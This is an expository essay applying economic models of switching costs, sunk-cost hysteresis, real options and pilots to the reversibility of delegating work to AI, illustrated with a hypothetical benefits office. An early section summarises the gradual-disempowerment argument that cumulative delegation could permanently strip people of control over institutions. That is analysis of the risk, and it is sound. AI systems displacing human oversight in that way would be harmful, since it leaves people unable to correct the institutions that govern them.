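# Reversibility of delegation to AI and switching costs in formal models

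## What it means to reverse a delegation, and what models assume about it

Delegating to AI means assigning an AI system a task or decision that people previously handled. Reversing the delegation means returning that task or decision to people. Formal models, which derive conclusions about costs and choices from explicit assumptions, are mostly about when an organization benefits from delegating. They may include only one assumption about reversal. That assumption matters because it determines whether a mistaken delegation causes a temporary or lasting loss.

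### One office and the terms it needs

Imagine a public office that decides 100,000 claims for disability benefits a year. Caseworkers read the files and approve or refuse. Then the office gives the decisions to an AI system. (All figures for this office are hypothetical.)

The office pays a set-up cost, the one-off cost of moving work from people to AI. It licenses the system, connects it to the case records, tests it on old files and pays severance to the caseworkers, for $4 million in all. To move the work back to people, the office would have to recruit and train caseworkers, rebuild its procedures and get out of its contract, at a reversal cost of $3 million. "Switching cost" means any one-off cost of changing arrangements, so it covers both.

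Part of the $4 million is a sunk cost, spending that the office cannot recover if it undoes the decision. If it can resell some equipment for $500,000, the other $3.5 million is sunk. That money is gone whether or not the office keeps the AI system. The $3 million reversal cost is still in the budget, and the office would spend it only if it went back.

Hysteresis is the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause does. Physicists use the word for iron that stays magnetic after the magnet is gone. Delegation shows hysteresis if an office starts using an AI system because it has become cheap and reliable, then keeps using it even after it becomes as expensive and error-prone as it was before the office adopted it.

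An office that replaces one AI vendor with another has not reversed the delegation, because no claim goes back to a caseworker. It still faces switching costs, such as a new contract, data transfer and fresh tests. The office could change vendors every year and have nobody left on staff who knows how to decide a claim, so strong competition among AI vendors is weak evidence that anyone can reverse a delegation.

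### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions simply because organizations keep delegating to AI, without any AI system seizing power. If so, reversing delegation is a problem for whole societies as well as for managers.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a firm needs workers, who then have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen these systems without it. The caseworkers in the benefits office are a small part of this dependence, since officials apply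 the law with some discretion and can refuse an order.

If AI systems take over the labor and the thinking, institutions no longer depend on people, and people are less able to steer them deliberately. A strike, for example, has little force when nobody needs the workers. Institutions may then drift away from what people want. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Drift also spreads between institutions, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that favor more replacement. The process ends in disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives.

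Kulveit and colleagues divide their case into six numbered claims, none of which states outright that people could not win back lost influence. In the sixth, they warn that disempowered people might be unable even to keep themselves alive, and they call this outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that implies a permanent loss. They address irreversibility more directly in the abstract, where they write of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", and in the conclusion, where they warn that the process may undermine society's usual means of correcting its course, possibly to the point where recovery is impossible.

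Several passages in between support that claim. One is historical. Past regimes did terrible things, but they still depended on human labor and cooperation, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Widespread delegation would remove that limit. Another passage concerns skills. Firms and individuals stop investing in abilities once they expect AI to take them over, which makes the handover more likely and more necessary. A third concerns force. A government with AI surveillance and policing might predict unrest and shut it down before protesters could exert any pressure. On this account, decision-makers who resist delegation also eventually lose their place to those who do not.

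Kulveit and colleagues make this case in words and do not model how difficult a return would be. They also hedge it ("could", "effectively", "potentially") and say that intervention is still possible today. The mechanisms they list are quite different. Lost skills make a return harder, while suppressing a protest movement removes the people who would have demanded a return but does not make the return itself any harder.

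### Free, costly or impossible

A modeler can treat reversal as free, impossible, or possible at a cost. If it is free, the organization compares costs at each moment and gives the work to the cheapest option, regardless of which one did it before. If it is impossible, delegation is an absorbing state, which in probability theory is a state that a process can enter but never leave.

The benefits office shows how much these assumptions can differ. Suppose a claim costs $56 when a caseworker decides it. With AI, the cost starts at $58, falls to $40 as the system improves, returns to $58 after a court ruling exposes the office to more lawsuits, and finally reaches $100. The office assumes each new cost is permanent, and it accepts a one-off cost only if the savings repay it within five years. It pays no switching costs in the first row of the table and $4 million to delegate in the other two.

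| Cost per claim with AI (with people: $56) | $58 | $40 | $58 again | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal is free | people | AI | people | people |
| Reversal costs $3 million | people | AI | AI | people |
| Reversal is impossible | people | AI | AI | AI |

When AI costs $40 a claim, the office saves $16 a claim, or $1.6 million a year, and recovers its set-up cost in two and a half years. When AI's cost returns to $58, caseworkers are again $2 cheaper per claim, but the office stays with AI because saving $200,000 a year would take fifteen years to recover the $3 million cost of switching back. At $100, switching back saves $4.4 million a year, and the office recovers that cost in about eight months.

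An observer who watched only the first three periods could not tell whether reversing the delegation was impossible or just had a high switching cost. The difference shows only when something goes wrong badly enough to justify that cost.

Published models can also mix the assumptions. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) simulates AI's effects on economic growth and lets users choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good. The second option is an absorbing state for workers, not for tasks. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, but it applies them to computing equipment and other capital, so data centers can be slow to build while displaced workers either move without friction or never return.

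### A model in which going back is free

Task-based models describe production as a collection of tasks that technology reallocates between people and machines; the usual reference is the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. A recent related model, in Banerjee and Singh's *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), is explicit enough to check whether it treats reversal as free. In this model, an organization divides a task among people and AI systems to minimize its total cost.

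Banerjee and Singh include risk in the cost of using each person or AI system. They add a penalty λR to the ordinary cost C, where R measures the risk (errors, staff turnover, legal exposure, damage to reputation) and λ measures how much the organization cares about risk. With λ at 1.5, the caseworkers' $56 could consist of $50 in pay and overheads plus 1.5 times a risk of $4, and the AI system's $40 could be $10 plus 1.5 times a risk of $20. If the court ruling raises the AI system's risk to $32, its total cost becomes $58.

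Moving a small share δ of the task from a person to an AI system changes total cost by δ times the difference between the AI system's risk-adjusted cost and the person's. If AI is cheaper, every such move saves money, so the organization keeps moving work until the person has none left. Under the resulting substitution principle, the whole task goes to the cheapest performer unless costs are equal or an outside rule prevents it.

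Nothing in that calculation depends on who performed the task before. When the order of costs reverses, the task moves, in either direction and with no switching cost. Banerjee and Singh show that small changes in cost often leave the allocation unchanged, but this is not hysteresis, because the threshold is the same whichever way costs are moving. A model with sunk costs has two thresholds, one for delegating the task and one for taking it back. The check therefore succeeds for this model, but that doesn't establish that it would for every task-based model, and Banerjee and Singh themselves treat the absence of friction as a simplification.

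### Irreversibility without switching costs

The same work nevertheless includes a result titled "Irreversibility of Automation" (Corollary 5). Under this corollary, work never returns to an employee once an AI system is strictly cheaper than that employee after adjusting for risk, provided that the employee's cost and the organization's constraints stay fixed, switching costs are negligible, and the cost of AI never rises.

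The result follows because AI is cheaper at the start, its cost never rises, and the employee's cost stays the same. AI is therefore cheaper at every later date, and a cost-minimizing organization gives no work to the employee when AI can do it for less. Work may move from one AI system to another, which is a change of supplier, but none of it returns to the employee.

The result is correct, but most of it is already in the premises. If AI's advantage is assumed never to shrink, it follows that nobody takes the work back. Banerjee and Singh more or less concede this when they write that irreversibility "is not absolute" and that improved employee skills, greater AI risk or new regulation could undo it. In this model, a law requiring people to decide at least a tenth of all claims would immediately return exactly a tenth of them to caseworkers. Their list also includes switching costs large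 enough to matter, which is puzzling because a cost of going back gives an organization that prefers AI no reason to do so.

They also infer from the corollary that AI adoption is path-dependent. That seems wrong in the usual sense, where history affects the outcome, because two firms with the same costs today make the same choice today, whatever either did last year.

In Banerjee and Singh's example of a professional services firm, an analyst costs $101,500 a year after adjusting for risk, and the AI system costs about $41,000. Raising the AI system's legal exposure to a level meant to resemble healthcare or defense increases its cost to roughly $65,000, still well below the analyst's. On their baseline figures, the AI risk would have to triple, from $20,000 to about $60,000, before the firm preferred the analyst again. These numbers come from chosen parameters, not a real firm, but they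 illustrate how delegation can last for years without lock-in.

The premise most open to doubt is that the cost of human work stays constant. Banerjee and Singh note that displaced workers may push wages down, which would make a return to human work more likely. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disinvestment in skills, which would have the opposite effect by making capable people scarce. Neither work estimates which effect is larger.

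### Why a delegation lasts

Delegation can persist because nobody wants to reverse it, because reversal costs too much, or because those who want it can no longer order it. In all three cases, an outside observer sees the AI system deciding claims year after year, but the remedies differ. A grant to the benefits office covering the full $3 million cost of reversal, for example, would work only in the second case. If AI still costs $40 a claim and caseworkers cost $56, the office turns the grant down because it would not go back even if switching were free. If AI costs $58, the office takes the grant and rehires caseworkers. If the people who want caseworkers back have no authority over the office, the grant goes unclaimed.

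Corollary 5 covers only the case where nobody wants to reverse the delegation. Despite its title, it lends little support to the idea that disempowerment is irreversible, because the firm in the model could take the work back immediately and at no cost if its preferences changed. Kulveit and colleagues need a stronger result, since their point about skills concerns the cost of reversing a delegation and their point about surveillance and protest concerns the authority to reverse it.

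The word "nobody" also needs some care, because the only preference that counts in Banerjee and Singh's model is the organization's wish to keep its risk-adjusted cost down. Claimants matter to the extent that they can sue or embarrass the office, since lawsuits and bad publicity enter the risk term. An office might be content with its AI system while most of the people it serves would rather have a person read their file. The delegation then lasts because the managers prefer it and the claimants have no power to choose otherwise. A grant to the office would not give claimants that power, but a legal right to have a caseworker decide their claims might.

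## How sunk costs create a range in which nothing changes

After the court ruling, the benefits office kept its AI system even though caseworkers had become $2 a claim cheaper, because it wanted any one-off cost repaid within five years. A more patient office would rehire its caseworkers if it expected the new costs to last. At an interest rate of 2.5%, saving $200,000 a year forever is worth $8 million, well above the $3 million cost of going back. If the office thought the costs might change again, it might do better to stay with AI, and economists have a standard model of why.

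In the model, a rational office stays with AI because if it went back to caseworkers and later wanted AI again, it would have to pay for the set-up a second time. This is consistent with the familiar advice to ignore sunk costs, since the office is avoiding a future bill rather than trying to justify the $4 million it has already spent. In the sunk-cost fallacy, people persist with a failing project because they have already put so much into it.

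Some costs of an AI system do not work this way. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, separates sunk costs from fixed costs, which a firm pays only while it operates. A subscription that the office can cancel is a fixed cost, while the cost of testing the system on old files is sunk. Pindyck also warns against counting on resale. A steel company can sell its mill to a competitor, but it will want to sell when the steel industry is doing badly, and the mill will then be worth little to anyone. An office would have the same trouble selling a claims system that the courts had just made expensive to use.

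### Dixit's model, step by step

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that can pay to enter a market and pay to leave it while the price of its product moves at random. To apply the model to delegation, let P be the yearly value to an organization of having AI do the work, before paying for the AI system. P is mainly the staff costs saved, minus the damage from any extra mistakes. Running the system costs w a year, so AI's yearly advantage over leaving the work to people is P − w. Delegating costs k once, and reversing the delegation costs l once. The organization discounts future money at the rate ρ.

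P follows a geometric Brownian motion, so it keeps rising or falling by small random percentages. The volatility σ measures the size of these changes. At σ = 0.1, P typically moves by about 10% in a year. Without a trend, the best forecast of P at any later date is its value today.

If P never moved, the organization would delegate when P was above w + ρk, the running cost plus a year's interest on the set-up cost. Economists call this the full cost. It would go back when P was below w − ρl. These are the two triggers, the levels at which it becomes worthwhile to delegate or to reverse. To find them when P does move, Dixit first writes down what the organization is worth in each state. With people doing the work, it is worth

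V₀(P) = B·P^β

and with AI doing the work, it is worth

V₁(P) = P/ρ − w/ρ + A·P^(−α).

In V₁, P/ρ − w/ρ is the expected value of running the AI system forever, and A·P^(−α) is the value of being able to go back. V₀ is entirely the value of being able to delegate later. A·P^(−α) and V₀ are therefore option values, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The exponents β and −α are the two solutions for x of ½σ²x(x − 1) = ρ. The equation holds because an option pays nothing while its owner waits, so its value must grow on average at the discount rate. Because β is positive and −α is negative, the option to delegate becomes more valuable as P rises, while the option to go back becomes less valuable.

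That leaves four unknowns: A, B, the trigger for delegating (P_H) and the trigger for reversal (P_L). Dixit needs four conditions to find them. Two are known as value matching:

V₁(P_H) − V₀(P_H) = k

V₀(P_L) − V₁(P_L) = l

At a trigger, the organization's gain from switching equals the switching cost. If the gain were larger, the organization should have switched earlier, and if it were smaller, it should wait.

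The other two conditions are known as smooth pasting:

V₁′(P_H) = V₀′(P_H)

V₁′(P_L) = V₀′(P_L)

The two value functions must have the same slope at each trigger. Suppose that at P_H the value of having delegated rose more steeply with P than the value of not having delegated. The organization could then wait briefly, delegate if P rose, and keep its people if P fell. On average, this would be better than delegating immediately, so P_H could not be the best trigger.

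### What the numbers look like

In Dixit's central case, running the AI system costs w = 1 a year, setting it up costs k = 4, and going back costs l = 0. The discount rate is ρ = 2.5%, and the yearly benefit of delegation has volatility σ = 0.1 and no trend. Without uncertainty, the organization would delegate when the benefit rose to 1.1 and reverse when it fell to 1. With uncertainty, it delegates at 1.467 and reverses at 0.766. Between these two triggers, the organization keeps its current arrangement, whether or not it has delegated. This range of inaction is seven times as wide as it would be without uncertainty.

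The organization will accept annual losses of up to 23% of its running costs before it goes back, even though going back is free. It waits because it would have to pay k again if it later resumed delegating.

The option values explain the width of the range. At P = 1.467, running the AI system forever is worth 18.66 after running costs, and the option to go back adds 3.87. The total is 22.53 against a set-up cost of 4, so a manager who only compared benefits with costs would have delegated long before P reached this level. But delegating uses up the option to delegate later, which is worth 18.53, and this leaves a net value of 4, equal to the set-up cost. Pindyck counts the lost option value as a sunk cost in its own right, and here it is more than four times the set-up cost.

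Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, apply the same accounting to a firm choosing how much capital to buy. The option to sell capital later makes the firm more willing to invest now, and the option to buy more later makes it less willing. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, point out that the firm's caution comes from being able to invest later, not from irreversibility, which only removes the option to sell.

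Some organizations feel they must adopt AI now or miss their chance. If they are right, then in Dixit's central case they have no option to delay, and the trigger for delegating drops from 1.467 to about 0.91, which is below the running cost. An organization would accept an initial loss because AI might become more valuable and it can leave for free if that doesn't happen.

Even a small set-up cost creates a sizeable range. When Dixit cuts the set-up cost k from 4 to 0.4, the upper trigger is still 15% above full cost and the lower trigger 13% below the running cost (his "variable cost"). The range runs from about 0.87 to 1.17, which is more than two-fifths of its original width, although the set-up cost is only one-tenth as large.

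As a worked example, suppose AI costs the benefits office a steady $40 a claim to run and P starts at $56, the caseworkers' cost. The interest rate and volatility are Dixit's. Per claim handled in a year, the set-up cost is $40 and the reversal cost is $30.

If P never changed, the office would delegate above $41 and go back below $39.25. With uncertainty about P, it delegates above about $51.60 and goes back below about $31.70. The court ruling adds $18 a claim in legal costs and lowers P to $38. An office that expected P to stay there would rehire its caseworkers, but one that expects more surprises keeps the AI system until the loss reaches about $8.30 a claim.

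Dixit (1992) concludes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that a great deal of inertia is optimal for decisions made under uncertainty. An outsider who sees an agency keep a loss-making AI system therefore can't infer that its managers are careless.

### Raising the cost of going back

Dixit's central case sets the reversal cost, l, to zero. The table gives the solutions to his four conditions as l rises and everything else stays the same. The figures are illustrative and in units of the yearly running cost.

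| Reversal cost l | Delegates at | Reverses at | Would reverse at, without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.467 | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.556 | 0.653 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.630 | 0.519 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.690 | 0.331 | 0.50 |
| above 40 | 1.714 | never | never |

The last row follows from a limit on how much the organization can lose. P never falls below zero in this model, so an AI system that has become worthless costs its owner w a year and no more. Paying w forever has a present value of w/ρ, or 40. Once l is above 40, going back costs more than the worst that can happen by staying, and the organization never goes back. The option to reverse is then worth nothing and drops out of V₁, which leaves a simple formula for the delegation trigger:

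P_H = β/(β − 1) × (w + ρk) = 1.558 × 1.1 ≈ 1.71

For a single rational decision-maker, a higher reversal cost both discourages delegation and makes it persist, but the second effect is much larger. Between the top and bottom rows, the delegation trigger rises by only 17%, while the reversal trigger falls from 0.766 to nothing. An organization that is about to delegate sees AI doing well, so any return to people is probably many years off, and its heavily discounted cost hardly affects the decision. Similarly, in Dixit and Pindyck's model, the outlook for resale prices has very little effect on the decision to invest.

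In Dixit's model, organizations hesitate only a little before entering arrangements they can't leave. This weakens the hope that they will protect themselves by refusing.

### When some of the money comes back

Organizations can sometimes recover part of what they spend. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) study a firm that sells capital for less than it paid. The firm buys capital when the revenue from its last unit would otherwise rise above an upper limit, sells when that revenue would otherwise fall below a lower limit, and does nothing in between. Fully irreversible and freely reversible investment are the extreme cases of this rule.

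*Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* calculates the two limits of the range in which a firm neither buys nor sells capital. Even when the gap between the purchase and sale prices is small, these limits are closer to those for complete irreversibility than to those for free reversibility.

In Dixit's central case, the range similarly runs from about 0.84 to 1.39 if the organization recovers half of its set-up cost on leaving, still nearly four-fifths of its original width. If it recovers nine-tenths, the range runs from about 0.95 to 1.27. The range disappears only when the organization recovers the full cost. Shackleton and Wojakowski (2001), in *Reversible, Flow Options*, show that the two triggers then merge and the firm switches back and forth at a single level, 1.1 in this example. Banerjee and Singh's model, with its single threshold, corresponds to this case of full recovery,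 but even a modest sunk cost creates a wide range in which the organization doesn't switch.

### Lasting and passing shocks

How long an organization puts up with losses also depends on how long it expects them to last. Baldwin (1989), in *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, finds that the range still tends to widen as sunk costs rise under a much broader class of random processes than Dixit's. But when shocks are more persistent, well-entrenched firms become more likely to leave, and the range narrows for firms on the margin. This is probably because a firm can sit out a bad year but has less to gain from waiting if the next year is likely to be bad too. By this logic, an office would keep its AI system through a month of outages but be quicker to drop it over a change in the law.

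Baldwin also finds that the effect of volatility depends on the process that produces it. In Dixit's model, more volatility leads to more inaction. For example, doubling σ to 0.2 raises the delegation trigger in the bottom row of the table from 1.71 to 2.62. Dixit's result is for one kind of random walk, which the value of AI-run work may not follow.

A temporary shock can also have lasting effects. *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) gives a theoretical basis for the claim that large swings in exchange rates, such as the dollar's rise from 1980 to 1985, can permanently change how trade responds to exchange rates. Exporters who pay to enter a market while its currency is strong may stay after it weakens. A vendor that sold AI services below cost for two years could have the same effect. Organizations pushed past the upper trigger would stay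 when prices returned to normal, as long as the value of the service remained above the lower trigger. A discount too small to push any organization past the upper trigger would have no lasting effect.

### How well the translation holds

In Dixit's central case, P has no trend, but AI systems have been improving. If P grows by 1% a year on average, the triggers fall from 1.467 and 0.766 to about 1.39 and 0.72. Organizations delegate sooner, and they tolerate larger losses because they expect the system to recover.

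The assumption that P can't fall below zero is harder to defend. A product's price can't be negative, but an AI system can do more damage than the staff savings are worth. When lawsuits brought the cost of AI to $100 a claim in the earlier example, P was $56 − $60, or −$4. Such losses have no fixed limit, so a reversal cost above w/ρ would not guarantee that an organization keeps using AI forever. "Never" in the table means only that no loss allowed by this model would lead the organization to reverse.

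In some models of this type, the firm is not reluctant to quit. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studies a research project with an unpredictable outcome. The firm is slow to start, as in Dixit's model, but may abandon the project quickly when profitability falls, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. An AI system that is still largely an experiment may be closer to her case than to Dixit's.

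The most serious mismatch is in how the model treats decay. Dixit's firm has to pay the whole of k again if it leaves and returns, as if the abandoned project became worthless immediately, while the cost of leaving, l, never changes. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* (Dumas, 1989) gives a case where the assumption of immediate worthlessness makes sense. Spending on advertising and dealerships soon loses its value if a firm stops using it. Firms outside the market therefore wait for very good conditions before entering, and firms inside it bear large losses before leaving.

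In delegation, human skill is the asset that sits idle. An office that goes back to using caseworkers can often keep its software, data connections and test results, so delegating again may cost much less than k. The range in Dixit's central case is then too wide, because it comes entirely from having to pay k twice. Caseworkers who no longer decide claims get out of practice or leave, so l probably rises the longer the delegation lasts. Dumas's reasoning still applies if human skill takes the place of advertising. Organizations would hesitate to give up a skill they might have to rebuild, and also to pay for rebuilding it once it was lost.

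Dixit and Pindyck come closer to this situation with a model in which the resale price of capital falls over time. In one example, a unit of capital costs 3 to buy and sells for 1. With constant prices, the firm sells when demand falls below 0.098 on their scale. If the resale price is falling at 20% a year, the firm initially sells when demand falls below 0.246, because waiting reduces what it gets for the capital. When the purchase price is also rising, the range of inaction in their simulations starts out narrower than with constant prices and later becomes wider.

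By analogy, an organization that expected the cost of reversing delegation to rise would be unusually quick to reverse it in the first years and unusually slow afterwards. The analogy isn't exact, because the resale price in the model falls over time whether or not the firm has bought anything, while human skill starts to fade only once the organization delegates the work and people stop doing it.

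## The value of waiting and of limited trials before delegating

In Dixit's model, the value of AI-run work keeps changing, and the organization's uncertainty never ends. But some doubts about an AI system can be resolved, such as when a court rules on whether automated decisions are lawful or an auditor finishes checking a system that other agencies already use. An organization that expects an answer soon has an extra reason to wait, a result economists first worked out for decisions about land.

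Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody can undo the development and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. People who leave the land wild can still build on it once they know more, but if they build now, later news about the value of the wilderness is useless to them. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept of option value that depended on people disliking risk, whereas quasi-option value applies even to someone who cares only about average results.

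Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than someone who doesn't. He called this the irreversibility effect.

### A two-period example

Suppose an agency can give some of its work to an AI system for two periods. With probability 0.7 the system is sound, and delegation gains the agency 10 a period compared with leaving the work to people. Otherwise the system is unsound, and delegation loses 15 a period. The agency will learn which it is before period two, whatever it does in period one. There is no set-up cost and no discounting. (The numbers are invented.)

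On average, a period of delegation is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so delegating irrevocably now is worth 5 over two periods. If the agency waits, it gains nothing in period one and delegates in period two only if the system is sound, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better, even though delegating now has a positive expected value.

An agency that overlooked the coming news would value waiting at 2.5, the average for one period, instead of 7. The difference of 4.5 is the quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from the 30% chance of avoiding a loss of 15.

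Now suppose the agency can return the work to people before period two at a reversal cost R. If the system proves unsound, it will do so as long as R is below 15. Delegating now is then worth

2.5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × R = 9.5 − 0.3R.

Delegating now, with the option to reverse at cost R, beats waiting when R is below about 8.3, because the agency gains 2.5 in period one in exchange for a 30% chance of having to pay R. Once R reaches 15, reversal costs as much as keeping the unsound system, so delegating now is worth 5 again.

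If R is 12, the agency would take the work back from an unsound system, but it should still have waited, because delegating immediately is worth only 5.9. A successful reversal therefore does not prove that the original decision to delegate was reasonable.

Reversal costs discourage delegation much more in this example than in Dixit's model, where even a prohibitive cost raised the delegation trigger by only 17%. The difference is mostly due to timing, since the agency here has a 30% chance of wanting to reverse the delegation after only one period. A high reversal cost can therefore make organizations cautious, but mainly when they expect bad news early.

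### What can remove the reason to wait

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. He calls this independent learning. If the agency could discover that a system was unsound only by using it, waiting would be worth 2.5 and delegating now would be better at any reversal cost.

Organizations can also learn from each other. Pindyck discusses firms that could find out whether a research program is feasible by watching others attempt it. Each firm then has a reason to let another go first, and possibly none invests. Public agencies could end up in the same position with AI, each waiting to learn from another's experience.

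Competition weakens the case for waiting. If the agency were a firm that would lose more than 2 by adopting late, its best choice would be to delegate irrevocably now, despite a 30% chance of losing 15 in each period. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that those who resist delegation lose their place, firms could face this kind of loss, and each could be acting sensibly on its own figures by delegating early.

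The irreversibility effect holds for all-or-nothing choices like the agency's, but economists have disputed how far it extends to decisions about how much to develop or invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds more widely than most economists recognized. But it fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to accept less benefit in one period for more in another.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

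Instead of waiting or delegating fully, an organization can, for example, rent a system and cancel if things go badly. In a two-period example of Pindyck's, a firm enters a market that will either double in size or disappear, with equal probability. The firm will pay up to 16.7 a period if it has to commit to both payments in advance, but up to 22.2 if it can stop after the first. An AI contract that is easy to cancel can likewise be worth a higher price.

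In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a limited pilot, or wait. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. He chose the model's numbers to illustrate the possible outcomes and did not estimate them from firms' records.

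In each period, the firm's surplus from AI is A·k·m. Here m is the quality of the best available AI (the "frontier"), k is the firm's ability to use it, and A is the importance of the work. Today's values are m₀ and k₀. The future frontier, M, is uncertain and has an average of μ. Deployment has a sunk cost I, and δ discounts the second period. The three payoffs are

Deploy = A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

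Wait = δ·E[max(A·k₀·M − I, 0)]

Pilot = −p + δ·E[max(A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I, 0)]

where E means the expected value.

A firm that deploys earns a surplus immediately, and running the system increases the firm's capability by d. The system then gains only a share ρ of any progress at the frontier. (In Dixit's model, ρ was the discount rate.) The system stays as it was when installed if ρ is 0 and keeps up fully if ρ is 1, perhaps because the firm can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it.

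A firm that waits sees the new frontier before it decides whether to pay I. The zero in the formula represents its right to decline. A pilot costs p and earns no operating surplus, but it raises the firm's capability by ℓ, and the firm keeps the same right to decline.

Faster progress can delay commitment because the three choices benefit from it unequally. If the future frontier rises by one unit, the value of deploying rises by δ·A·(k₀ + d)·ρ, and the value of waiting rises by δ·A·k₀ times the probability that the firm will want to adopt later. When ρ is low, a firm that has already deployed gets little of the improvement, while a firm that waited can get all of it by adopting later.

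The table uses Tewari's illustrative settings, with today's frontier set to 1. The values for waiting and piloting are his, and the values for deploying follow from his formula.

| Expected future frontier | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, ρ = 0.2 | Deploy, ρ = 0.6 | Deploy, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | −0.022 | 0.092 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.206 | 0.434 |
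| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.548 | 0.947 |

With ρ at 0.6, the firm should wait if it expects slow progress, deploy if it expects moderate progress, and pilot if it expects fast progress. Deployment is worth more than twice as much under fast progress as under moderate progress, but piloting is worth even more. With ρ at 0.9, the firm should deploy whichever rate of progress it expects.

Greater uncertainty about the frontier also favors holding off, even if the average stays the same. It can raise the value of waiting and piloting, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints, but it doesn't change the value of deploying.

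Even under uncertainty, a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In the middle row, the learning is worth about 0.22 and the pilot costs 0.12. Tewari warns that a pilot built around one model's current interface may teach the firm little that it can use later. If ℓ is zero, a pilot gives the same result as waiting but costs more.

Because the model's surplus is never negative, a firm that deploys never has a reason to return the work to people, which is an important gap for anyone interested in reversal. At worst, the firm pays too much for a system that falls behind, which is closer to the problem of changing suppliers. Tewari also treats the amount learned in a pilot as known in advance, but acknowledges that a real pilot may reveal whether the use is viable at all. For an agency worried about an unsound system, that discovery could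 be the main benefit of a pilot.

### Whether anyone would end the trial

Tewari's formula assumes that the firm drops the project whenever going ahead would lose money. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal questioned this kind of assumption in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). As Tewari summarizes their argument, a series of decisions counts as an option only if the organization has a credible right to proceed or not, a limited possible loss, and a real decision still to make. A trial that nobody would end doesn't meet that standard and is simply the first stage of delegation.

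In the two-period example, the value of a trial depends on whether the agency would abandon a system it found to be unsound. Suppose the agency can learn whether the system is sound only through a small trial in period one, at a cost of 1. If it always abandons an unsound system, the trial is worth 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 5 for delegating irrevocably now. If it goes ahead whatever the trial shows, the trial is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The two options break even when the chance of going ahead with an unsound system is 22%. Above that, the agency would do better to delegate immediately, because the trial delays the gains and provides too little protection in return.

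The same doubt applies to reversal after full delegation. A low reversal cost is worth little if the managers who chose the system also decide whether it has failed. With R at 5, delegating now is worth 8 if the agency is certain to take the work back from an unsound system. If there is only an even chance that it will, the value falls to 6.5, less than the 7 from waiting in the original example.

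Tewari recommends that firms identify which observable conditions would lead them to expand a pilot and which would lead them to abandon it. This probably helps, though a firm can always rewrite its own conditions. An agency could also keep its caseworkers on the payroll during the trial, so that it could end the trial without having to hire new ones.

### Do firms actually wait?

The most direct evidence comes from *Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Priyank Gandhi, Simi Kedia and colleagues. According to Tewari, it reports that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. It attributes the cuts to firms choosing to keep their options open because they were uncertain about the technology. The theory predicts this, but a firm might also cut investment because it expects AI to damage its business.

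*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares yields on US corporate bonds before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each standard deviation of extra workforce exposure to generative AI, the gap between a firm's bond yields and those of US government debt widened by nearly 0.08 percentage points. Share prices of exposed firms rose over the same period. Gandhi and colleagues argue that ChatGPT gave firms an option to replace workers, with unknown costs and chances of success. Shareholders gain most if replacement succeeds, while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails.

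That supports the idea that investors see AI adoption as an option, but it doesn't show that firms delay adopting AI. Gandhi and colleagues think firms are already adopting it, and cite a rise in technology-sector layoffs from about 95,000 in 2024 to over 170,000 in 2025.

Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, finds little sign that firms wait when uncertainty about AI rises. He builds an index of this uncertainty from more than 34,000 newspaper articles and estimates how the US economy responds when the index rises unexpectedly. Hourly earnings fall by about 0.1% and stay low, while hours worked fall by nearly 0.2% and recover after around ten months. Employment and industrial production hardly change. Reyes concludes that the effect is "not mainly about firms postponing costly hiring or investment", and suggests that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position.

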